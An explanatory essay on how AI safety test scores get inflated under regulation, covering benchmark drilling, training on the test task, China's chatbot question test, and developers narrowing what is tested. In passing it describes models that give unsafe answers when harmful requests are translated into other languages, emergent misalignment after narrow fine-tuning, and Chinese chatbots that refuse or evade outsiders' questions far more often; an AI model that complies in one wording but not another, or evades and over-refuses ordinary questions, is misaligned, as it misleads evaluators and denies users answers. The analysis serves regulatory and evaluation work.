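The worked example assumes that, before the law adds its stake, a unit of untested work earns the developer as much as a unit of tested work. Changing the return on untested work changes the result, sometimes in an unexpected direction. With a return of zero, the developer does no untested work even without the law, so the test can't draw effort away from it. With a return of 2 and no stake, the developer does 2 units of untested work and no tested work. Adding a stake of 1, which ruined the weaker kind of protection in the original example, now balances the two at 1.33 units each.

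A developer may earn a return on safety from its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot and suffer if it gives customers wrong legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agency will therefore pay more for a safer model, so the supplier earns something from safety even if no one blames it directly. But the supplier may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit.

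Customers' willingness to pay for safety is a good reason to doubt that developers would neglect all untested safety work, but this argument has limits. Tsoy considers minor errors, not catastrophic risks. If a model helps someone create a pathogen, most of the victims won't be its customers, and no customer will have paid to protect them. Customers will also pay more for a safer model only if they can tell it is safer. If they compare models by the same public benchmarks that the law uses, the market strengthens the incentive to focus on tested work instead of offsetting it.

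A developer's staff may care about safety for its own sake, which has much the same effect as a private return. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) analyses managers who put too many resources into the parts of their job that their employer measures well, and argues that a firm can reduce this bias by choosing its managers carefully. Strong rewards distort effort less when a manager already cares about the poorly measured parts. But a regulator doesn't choose a developer's managers and can't count on their motives.

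### Can a regulator see the effort?

Regulators see only some of a developer's safety work, for example through the EU's requirement to document adversarial tests. If they could see all of it, they would not need to rely on a test score. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when employers can't measure results well, they often restrict what workers may do. Rules about how a developer must test serve a similar purpose.

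Records of a developer's testing show quantity better than quality. A developer can report 1,000 hours of attacks on its model without revealing that most of that time went to variations on an attack it had already fixed. If a law then required 1,000 hours, the hours would become another target, and developers would again be tempted to do the easiest work that counts. Partial oversight still helps because it leaves less of the work entirely unobserved.

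### When a threshold lowers safety

A safety rule can do harm even when nobody games the measure. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study two companies that build a product in turn. A generalist develops a general-purpose model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. A safer product earns more, and the companies agree beforehand how to share the revenue. The regulator measures safety perfectly and sets a minimum for the finished product, which only the specialist has to meet.

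In the simplest example, two companies, a generalist and a specialist, equally split revenue that equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires 0.49, slightly below that level, the generalist can add nothing and still receive its share, because the specialist must then add all 0.49 itself and earns just enough to carry on. The generalist's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to about 0.005, and safety drops to 0.49.

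That drop is tiny, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With the same equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist prefers to go on as before, and if it is above 0.5, the rule can't make the product less safe than it was. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple model where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum will make the product less safe.

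The result depends on a rule that applies only to the specialist, while the generalist moves first and can leave the work to the specialist. When the regulator also sets a minimum for the generalist, the outcome can reverse. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

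Tsoy also lets the supplier move first but finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, firms negotiate fees after seeing how safe the supplier's model is, so a supplier that cuts back on safety gets paid less, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model the revenue shares are already fixed. Backfiring therefore seems most likely when a law requires testing of only the finished product and the company that built the underlying model has already secured its share of the revenue. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 apply to the developers of the underlying models, so these rules are less exposed to this problem.

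## When is a better score a real improvement?

If testers find that a model explains how to make a poison, its developer should change the model, and the score should rise. So a regulator can't treat a higher score as suspicious just because the developer changed the model in response to the test. It needs to find out whether the model became safer or only got better at the test.

### Three criteria

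One criterion is whether the gain carries over to parts of the domain that the developer hasn't seen, which follows from the definition of score inflation. In the refusal example, the score rose by 17 points and refusals across the domain rose by 2, so about 12 percent of the gain was real. Measuring the real gain as a proportion is useful because most preparation does at least a little good.

Checking for carry-over means looking for losses as well as gains. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving incorrect advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models with the same overall score can also have different faults, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same misalignment rate on one common test across eight separate kinds of bad behaviour.

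A criterion that is easier to apply is whether the gain persists when the format changes, since a tester only has to rewrite existing questions. In his interview with Eduwonkette, Koretz cites Audrey Qualls's view that pupils have really improved only if they can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". For a model, these might be an open question in place of a multiple-choice one. In *Machine Psychometrics*, a position paper from an AI company, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn that a model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply after a small change. It may also learn to write "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

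However, changing a test's format can make scores too low or too high. A model that can answer the question may fail because the instruction is unusual, and a developer who expects reworded questions can train the model on similar ones.

The last criterion is whether the test's author would still accept the score after learning how the developer obtained it. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early computer science paper on the problem, defines gaming as gaining an "unintended advantage" without dishonesty or rule-breaking. Whether an advantage is unintended depends on what the test's author had in mind. The criterion also covers scores raised without extra training, such as when a developer tests 20 versions of a model and reports the best result.

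But the author may not be the right person to ask. Researchers often build a benchmark to compare models, and a legislator who later adopts it draws a different conclusion from the scores, so the regulator's acceptance matters instead. Even so, a regulator who knowingly accepts drilled scores is wrong about what they show. Evidence on whether gains carry over should decide the matter where it exists, and the other two criteria are substitutes for when it doesn't.

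### Koretz's types of test preparation

Koretz distinguishes seven types of test preparation in *Measuring Up*, in a passage that Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) quote in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of these, namely more teaching, harder work and more effective work. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Each has a fairly close counterpart in AI development.

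| Type | In a school | In AI development | Is the gain real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Extra lessons in the whole subject | More safety training across many kinds of harm | Yes |
| Working harder | Teachers and pupils put in more effort | More staff and computing time spent on finding and fixing faults | Yes |
| Working more effectively | Better teaching methods | A training method that helps the model recognise harmful intent in any wording | Yes |
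| Reallocation | Moving class time to topics in the test | Moving testers from unlisted attacks to the categories in the test | Depends on what the developer drops |
| Alignment | Matching lessons to official standards | Choosing training data to match a law's list of risks | Depends on what the developer drops |
| Coaching | Practising the test's question types | Training on the benchmark's format, stock phrases or scoring rules | Mostly not |
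| Cheating | Giving pupils the answers | Training on the test items and their answers | No, or hardly |

Most people can see that extra lessons are good and leaked answers are bad, so the classification is useful mainly for the two middle rows, reallocation and alignment, which look like good management. A developer that moves ten engineers from working on obscure attacks to the risks a law names has done what the legislator asked. Koretz nevertheless calls alignment "just reallocation by another name", in a passage that Eduwonkette reproduces. Whether reallocation inflates scores depends on how important the neglected material is. Little is lost if the ten engineers had been working on attacks that nobody uses, but the score may considerably overstate the model's safety if they were the only people checking whether its protections work in Swahili.

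*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) concludes that matching a test to the official curriculum isn't enough to prevent score inflation. Similarly, a test that covers every risk in an AI law still includes only a small sample of the situations in which each risk can arise.

Coaching is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. A pupil who has never seen a multiple-choice sheet may score below their real level, and an hour's practice then makes the score more accurate. The score rises more than the pupil's knowledge does because the earlier score was misleadingly low. Something similar happened on a large scale with language models.

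### Training on the test task

Models released from late 2023 onward did much better on popular benchmarks than older models trained with the same amount of computation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt asked how much of this gain came from better preparation for the tests. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones with equal computation. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, the gap was 19 points.

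The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public collections. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models improved far more, sometimes from scores no better than random guessing, while the newer ones improved little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar material.

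The extra training also changed the rankings. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 family looked better than Llama 2, and no Pythia model did better than chance on either benchmark. Afterwards, all three families scored much the same for a given amount of computation. Progress since November 2023, measured by the change in the best scores at each level of computation, was about a sixth as large as it had been before the extra training.

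Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the cause "training on the test task". It includes any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing the mixture of training texts by its effect on benchmark scores. Contamination, by contrast, means the test's own items have leaked into the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including through paraphrased items and datasets derived from the benchmark.

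To find out why newer models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the researchers changed the question format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. The tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Removing the list of options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead there. If they had memorised the MMLU answers, at least part of that lead should have remained. The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

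The researchers had no access to most models' training data, so this is an inference, but an experiment supports it. They fine-tuned older models on the test task, which recreated gaps of about 9 and 22 points between these models and their earlier versions. Fine-tuning both versions further removed the gaps.

Whether this was gaming depends on what someone concludes from the scores. Answering multiple-choice questions is a real skill, and teaching it breaks no rule. But the 7 points on MMLU were nearly all inflation if someone takes them as evidence that a newer model knows more than an older one. The usual contamination checks wouldn't have revealed this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find exact copies, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. Such a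 search can find a copied question but isn't designed to flag thousands of different questions in the same style.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the remedy of equal preparation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. To measure how well the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88 percent of the time, up from 76 percent. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and are all well behind today's best, so the size of the effect in the best models is uncertain.

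Giving every model the same preparation makes sense when a regulator tests capability, because a malicious user could fine-tune the model too. It would undermine a propensity test, where the developer's own preparation is part of what the regulator wants to judge. If the regulator trained every model to refuse harmful requests before testing it, a careless developer's model would look like a careful developer's.

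### When a scoring rule favours real work

In Gibbons's example, some drilling was worthwhile however high or low the stakes were, because there was only one score and drilling raised it with little effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a second score can change this. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and an evaluator who sees only the resulting scores chooses how to combine them. Their example is a class with an exam and homework. A pupil can study, which helps with both, cheat in the exam, or copy the homework from the internet.

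Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law combines results from a public benchmark and an attack by hired experts. A unit of general safety training adds 2 points to each result. A unit of drilling on the benchmark adds 3 points to the benchmark result alone, and a unit spent blocking the experts' favourite tricks adds 3 points to the attack result alone. If only the benchmark counts, drilling raises the score more than general training does. If each result makes up half of the total, a unit of general training adds 2 points to the total and a unit of either shortcut adds 1.5. The developer will then put all its effort into general training, even though a shortcut is still the quickest way to improve either result by itself. In this example, giving the benchmark any weight between one-third and two-thirds has the same effect.

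Whether such weights exist depends on how efficient the shortcuts are. To replace one unit of general training without lowering either result, the developer needs 2/3 of a unit of drilling and 2/3 of a unit of blocking, or 4/3 units in total, so the swap takes more effort than it saves. If each shortcut added 5 points instead of 3, the swap would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units, leaving 0.2 to raise the results further. No choice of weights could then make the developer do general training. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds generally. A simple weighted sum is enough to induce the desired work unless the agent can swap that work for something that takes less effort without lowering any score, in which case no rule that rewards better scores will induce it.

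Laws usually set pass marks instead of adding up points. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to agents who don't fully know the rule. Suppose the model in the example starts from zero and must gain 20 points on each test. General training takes 10 units and the shortcuts take about 13.3, so requiring a pass on each test favors general training here too. But if the model has already passed the experts' attack and needs 6 more points on the benchmark, only the benchmark still matters, and drilling takes 2 units while general training takes 3.

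The two tests must also be open to different shortcuts. If the experts write their requests in the benchmark's style, the same drilling might add 3 points to both results, and the second test would add no information. Koretz (2005) recommends relying on multiple measures, and this model gives a formal reason to choose measures that a developer can't all raise with the same trick. The model's main weakness is its assumption that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each score. A regulator would have to estimate these effects, and developers would know more about them.

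### Cause and effect

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) explains why these numbers are hard to obtain. It imagines a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code is public. Applicants respond by contributing more. This improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers. If good programmers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions only change who gets hired. The company would see the same correlation between skill and contributions in both cases.

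They define the improvement from a rule as the average quality of people after they have responded to it, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. They then prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires working out what causes what. A regulator would therefore need more than a table of past benchmark scores and incidents. It would need something like the experiment with the older models, in which researchers changed the models' training and compared the results with those of the unchanged versions.

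Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a benchmark score can produce more than gaming, even though the score is a sign of safety and not a cause of it. In one of their examples, the rule depends only on a sign of quality, but people can change both the sign and an underlying cause. The formula for the effort this takes includes a term that links the two changes, much like the 0.5 in the earlier example of tested and untested work. The change in quality is the negative of that term. If the term is −0.5, working on the cause makes the sign easier to change, and quality rises by 0.5. Quality falls by 0.5 if the term is 0.5, because working on the cause then makes the sign harder to change. The same test can therefore make people better or worse, depending on the easiest way to do well on it.

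The definition is too generous for safety law in one respect, because it requires only that quality rise. The developer whose score rose 17 points would meet it, even though its real refusals improved by only 2 points. A regulator relying on the 97 percent figure also needs to know that the other 15 points did not reflect better refusals.

### Hard cases

Many safety researchers publish sets of harmful requests, and a developer may train its model to refuse them. This is often sensible, since people really make such requests. The training is an improvement to the extent that the model also refuses other harmful requests, and it does more good if the developer adds rewordings, other languages and similar-looking harmless requests that the model should answer. But the model's score on the published set is then weak evidence of how it handles other requests. A developer that trains on the set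 and still offers the score as evidence is gaming the benchmark, so it should either stop quoting the score or report the result on requests it has never used.

Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous biology, and removing the subject from the training data lowers them. This is a real improvement, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious will do badly on questions about it in every format, including questions it hasn't seen before. However, a model that can search the internet or read a paper that a user gives it may recover what the developer removed, so testers should allow it those tools. The developer also has to remove the whole subject. If it deletes only the papers that the benchmark's questions came from, the score will fall much further than the model's ability. Whether later training can restore the missing knowledge is a separate question.

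When a regulator publishes test scenarios, how to judge developers who train on them depends on why it published them. Suppose it issues 50 scenarios in which a model must hand a decision to a human. If these are all the situations the rule covers, training on them is compliance. If they are examples of a wider duty, training on them is still legitimate, but the regulator needs to test the model on other scenarios to find out whether it has learned the duty. If the regulator uses the published examples as the test anyway, it has no good reason to accuse developers of cheating, because the fault lies in its choice of test.

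Fixing a fault that an evaluator reported seems clearly proper, and ignoring it would be negligent, but the fix can raise the score on a repeat test much more than it improves the model. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 attacks, picked at random from a very large number, and 10 of them work. The developer then blocks exactly those 10. Repeating the same 200 attacks now finds no faults, but 200 new ones would again produce about 10 successes, because the model is almost as vulnerable to attacks in general as it was before. The fix is real, and worth having if attackers are likely to try those 10 first, but the fall from 5 percent to zero is almost entirely inflation. If the developer had instead found and corrected the common cause of the 10 failures, both sets of attacks would show the improvement.

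### When teaching to the test is the purpose

Some people defend teaching to the test by arguing that a good test describes what pupils ought to learn. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, describe the argument that test preparation could improve teaching if the test reflects demanding content and teachers follow it. Critics reply that test preparation crowds out better lessons. A report on mathematics assessment from the National Academies cites the principle that high-stakes tests can shift control of the curriculum from local schools to the body that sets the exam. People in education usually complain about this shift, but legislators writing safety law may want it, since the reason for a standard is that developers might otherwise work on something else.

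Koretz describes a head teacher who defended teaching to the test before an audience at Harvard. She argued that the state's test measured important knowledge, so children whose teachers taught to it would learn important things. Eduwonkette reports that Koretz calls this nonsense, because the test was still a small sample of what mattered. He also points out that some of the most serious score inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, whose testing programme was based on official standards.

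The defence does hold when the simplest way to pass is to do what the law requires. Suppose a law says that every image an AI model produces must carry a digital mark, and inspectors check 1,000 images. Marking every image is easier than working out which ones the inspectors will request, so the sample fairly represents the rest, however hard the developer worked to pass. The defence also holds when a test leaves out little that matters, as with the 50 scenarios if they really are the complete list.

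The case for treating a better score as a real improvement is much weaker for deliberate misuse, where the range of possible attacks has no obvious limit and the easiest way to pass is often to learn the test's patterns. Koretz pointed out in the interview that employers and universities won't rewrite their problems to look like the state exam. An attacker has even less reason to write requests in the style of a benchmark, and will soon drop any wording that the model has learned to refuse.

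## What has happened in China, where chatbots must pass a question test?

China comes closest to making market entry depend on test scores. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to show that the chatbot rarely gives prohibited answers, refuses certain questions and answers nearly all others. The official guidance suggests training the model on a bank of test questions and then testing it again. China is therefore a useful case for studying how a legal test changes what developers do, although much more is known about the procedure than about its effect on the models.

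### The rule and the standard

China's generative AI rules, issued in July 2023, require providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A draft from that April had demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this effectively impossible and describe how Chinese scholars and companies, including Baidu, got the final version softened. Standards bodies then wrote technical documents that were still burdensome but gave developers a clearer way to comply. A developer can test whether 90 percent of its chatbot's answers to a set of questions are acceptable, even though it can't promise that every answer will be true.

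The current pass marks come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard better known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and promoting separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, gender or age. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven violate other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services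 with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

### The questions and the pass marks

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
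| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

Developers must update all three banks at least once a month. The main text requires the 90 percent mark, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text's refusal rule has no percentages. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others.

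The limit on refusals rules out the easiest shortcut, which is to refuse everything. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that did this would score 100 percent on generated content, but it would fail the third test, whose questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. A developer therefore can't pass by blocking every question that mentions politics. This applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's point that a second score helps when the shortcut that raises the first doesn't also raise the second.

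Evasive answers are harder to catch. The standard doesn't define a refusal, so a model that changes the subject or recites a stock phrase may satisfy both limits. It also sets no general pass mark for accuracy or helpfulness, and developers only have to show that they have taken technical measures to improve them. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, developers have less reason to work on qualities that aren't scored.

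Because the tests average scores across risks, a model can also pass while getting every question about one risk wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer builds the smallest permitted banks, and that 50 of the 2,000 content questions and 20 of the 500 must-refuse questions are about separatism. Random samples will contain about 25 and 12 of these. A model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right will score about 97.5 percent on content and 96 percent on refusals, and pass both tests. A regulator would probably notice such an obvious fault when running its own checks, however.

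On paper, developers can't use filters to reach the 90 percent, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A developer that did only the minimum to pass the question test would still have to clean its training data. It may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It must also check at least 4,000 training items by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must be acceptable.

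### Training on a question bank

Section 5.1 of the standard suggests that developers build a bank of questions that can make the model produce risky answers, use it to "optimize the model", and then test the model again. The standard gives this as an example of a suitable safety measure and does not require it. But assessors check for measures of this kind and look for training records and test results as evidence, so training on test-like questions helps developers show compliance.

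The standard gives this bank a different name from the bank used to measure the 90 percent, but doesn't require developers to keep the two separate. A developer could train a model on all 2,000 questions and then draw 1,000 of them for its own assessment. Monthly updates make old questions less useful, but they do little to keep the score reliable if the developer writes the new questions and trains on them too.

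About 40 organisations drafted the standard. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which develop models it covers, as well as universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies have an interest in a test they can prepare for, but they also know better than most officials where models fail, and the list of drafters doesn't show who asked for which clause. Using known failures to improve a model is ordinary safety work, so section 5.1 isn't proof that industry wrote itself an easy test.

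### How filing works

Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from people who have been through it. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing between April and June 2024, before the current standard. The lawyers said the process kept changing, and their accounts sometimes contradicted each other.

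A company first registers its algorithm, which is mostly a formality. If the product is a generative service for the public, the authorities then ask for a more thorough filing. The company submits a report on its own security assessment, with attachments that include its blocked keywords and test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before release. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer remarked that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may be stuck in this loop for a long time.

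Experts disagree about whether to call this a licence. Bit Wise quotes two of them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments, while Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' account of repeated testing favours Sheehan's reading for public chatbots. It also means that acceptance depends on whether the regulator is satisfied, and a score of 90 percent in the company's own report may not be enough.

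Press reports suggest that officials have asked for at least ten times as many questions as the 2025 standard requires. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), cited unnamed sources who said the regulator required between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test for safe answers. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Another press account, in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, quotes an employee of a Hangzhou AI company as saying that a special CAC team carried out the audit in the company's conference room.

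The CAC doesn't publish its own questions, which probably does more than the monthly updates to keep scores meaningful. It is not public whether officials repeat questions in later rounds. If they do, a company can fix just those answers, like the developer in the earlier example that blocked only the ten attacks an evaluator had found. Some questions seem designed to defeat simple word matching. A reader's comment on the first Language Log post reproduces several from the Financial Times that were written at Fudan University, which also helped draft the standard. One is how to criticise the economic policies of "a certain large Asian country".

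The number of approved services has grown fast. Singer and Sheehan give 64 filings for 2023 and 238 for 2024. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 August 2026 it had reached 1,112, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Singer and Sheehan take the earlier acceleration as a sign that the government is increasingly confident it can control what models write. But companies may also have become better at preparing, or officials quicker at approving. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, because Bit Wise found that the government releases only successful filings. Without the number of failures, outsiders can't calculate a pass rate or see whether it has risen faster than the models have improved.

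Companies can also respond by avoiding the test. Bit Wise suggests that some may concentrate on business customers, or launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. A product that calls a model that already has a filing needs only a local registration, and 731 products had one by the end of August 2026. These products rely on the filed model's test result, even though their makers may have given the model different instructions or tools.

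### How Chinese models behave outside the test

Comparing each model's score in the official test with its behaviour on new questions would provide the most useful evidence. The authorities don't publish the scores, so outside studies can show only whether Chinese models are cautious on questions that neither the regulator nor the developer wrote.

A study in PNAS Nexus put more than 100 political and social questions to Chinese models, including BaiChuan, DeepSeek and ChatGLM, and to models from elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, according to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*, a Croatian news report. When they did answer, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. One model, asked about internet censorship in China, left out the Great Firewall, the state system that blocks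 foreign websites, and replied that the authorities manage the internet in accordance with the law. Such an answer could satisfy both a limit on prohibited content and a limit on refusals.

Accuracy varies too much among the Chinese models to support a general conclusion about them. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22 percent of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8 percent, below the 10 percent maximum for non-Chinese models given in Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*. The researchers also caution that state pressure may not explain every difference, because Chinese models may learn from texts that reflect a different culture and language.

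NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten claims about China that NewsGuard considered false and that Chinese state media or social media accounts had spread. The chatbots failed to refute the claims in 53 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for ten Western models, according to Sostav's *Китайские чат-боты не смогли опровергнуть половину ложных утверждений*. The Chinese chatbots refused to answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the Western models. If the failures include refusals, as the report implies, refusals account for about four-fifths of the gap in failure rates.

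The models also refuse questions written by outsiders, which suggests that they have learned more than a list of forbidden sentences. They may even refuse too often. A model could stay within the 5 percent limit on refusals when its developer chooses the questions and still refuse a quarter of someone else's questions on related subjects. But the comparison is loose, because some of NewsGuard's questions may touch on topics that models must avoid under the standard.

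A change between versions of the same model is better evidence of pressure, because differences in culture or language are less likely to explain it. DeepSeek's V3-0324, an upgrade of V3, was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original, according to SpeechMap data cited in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. The China Media Project thinks it likely that DeepSeek's success had brought closer government attention. If so, the company was responding to more than the need to pass the test. Developers in China have reason to worry about what their chatbots tell users after approval, and Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the CAC and providers once a model is online. Developers therefore have a motive to make their chatbots refuse unfamiliar sensitive questions too.

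Two separate questions are how well the refusals carry over to other languages and wordings, and how a company's own chatbot differs from a downloaded copy of the same model. The downloaded copy runs without the company's filters. Refusals the model has learned, as the standard intends, should largely remain, but those that came from a filter will disappear. Asking both versions the same questions in several languages would distinguish learned refusals from those produced by a filter.

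### Why dangerous capabilities are different

The Chinese test covers what a chatbot tells people, and none of its 31 risks is an ability such as hacking or designing a pathogen. A tester can judge an answer by reading it, without having to draw out the model's full abilities as a capability test requires. Chinese developers also want a high score and keep training until they get it, whereas developers subject to capability thresholds benefit from a low one. China's experience therefore offers little guidance on half-hearted capability testing.

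The 90 percent mark would also be far too lenient for the worst kinds of misuse. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may have relaxed a little because a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen doesn't spread like a viral post. The harm from such slips adds up slowly, so a government trying to prevent them can tolerate a few. But one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be enough to cause great harm if it reached the wrong person.

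## How can a developer pass by narrowing what is tested?

China's standard specifies which risks developers must cover and how many questions they must ask. Under European and American rules, developers mostly make these choices themselves, so they can influence a result before anyone runs the model. They can leave out risks or languages on which the model would do badly, or versions of the model that would score poorly. This requires no extra training, and each test they report may still be sound.

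### Choosing the questions

A developer's broadest choice is which risks count. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, compares old and new wordings. One framework had a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way. A model that could do this, but that nobody has yet used for it, crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one, so a capability test alone can no longer show that a model has crossed the threshold.

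The choice of language can matter as much. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In English, none of its answers to 75 harmful requests was unsafe, so a developer that tested only in English could have reported a perfect score. When the same requests were in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of 375 answers (9.3 percent) were unsafe. The exact rates are uncertain, because software translated the requests and another small model judged the answers. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could also be as high as about 5 percent.

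A claim to have tested many languages may not fill this gap. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 resources covering Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages.

The format of the questions can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers later ran both models in a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. Readers of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no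 better at virology.

### Choosing the model

A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and may keep changing the model after release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders could match nine companies' published safety results to the models those companies offer. Seven of the companies published safety figures, but only Anthropic named the exact version it tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, names the tested models only by family, while the company's programming interface offers dated versions. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version they were using was the one in the report.

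Anthropic says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. But some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is cautious for dangerous capabilities, but it would be misleading for refusal rates.

The developer also decides whether to test the bare model or the full product, including its tools and filters. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own programming interface does not apply the same filter. A developer could measure refusals with every filter switched on and hacking ability with every tool switched off, and both results would look reassuring even though neither described the product as people use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and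 biological tests, therefore asks developers to specify the exact version they tested and which safeguards were active.

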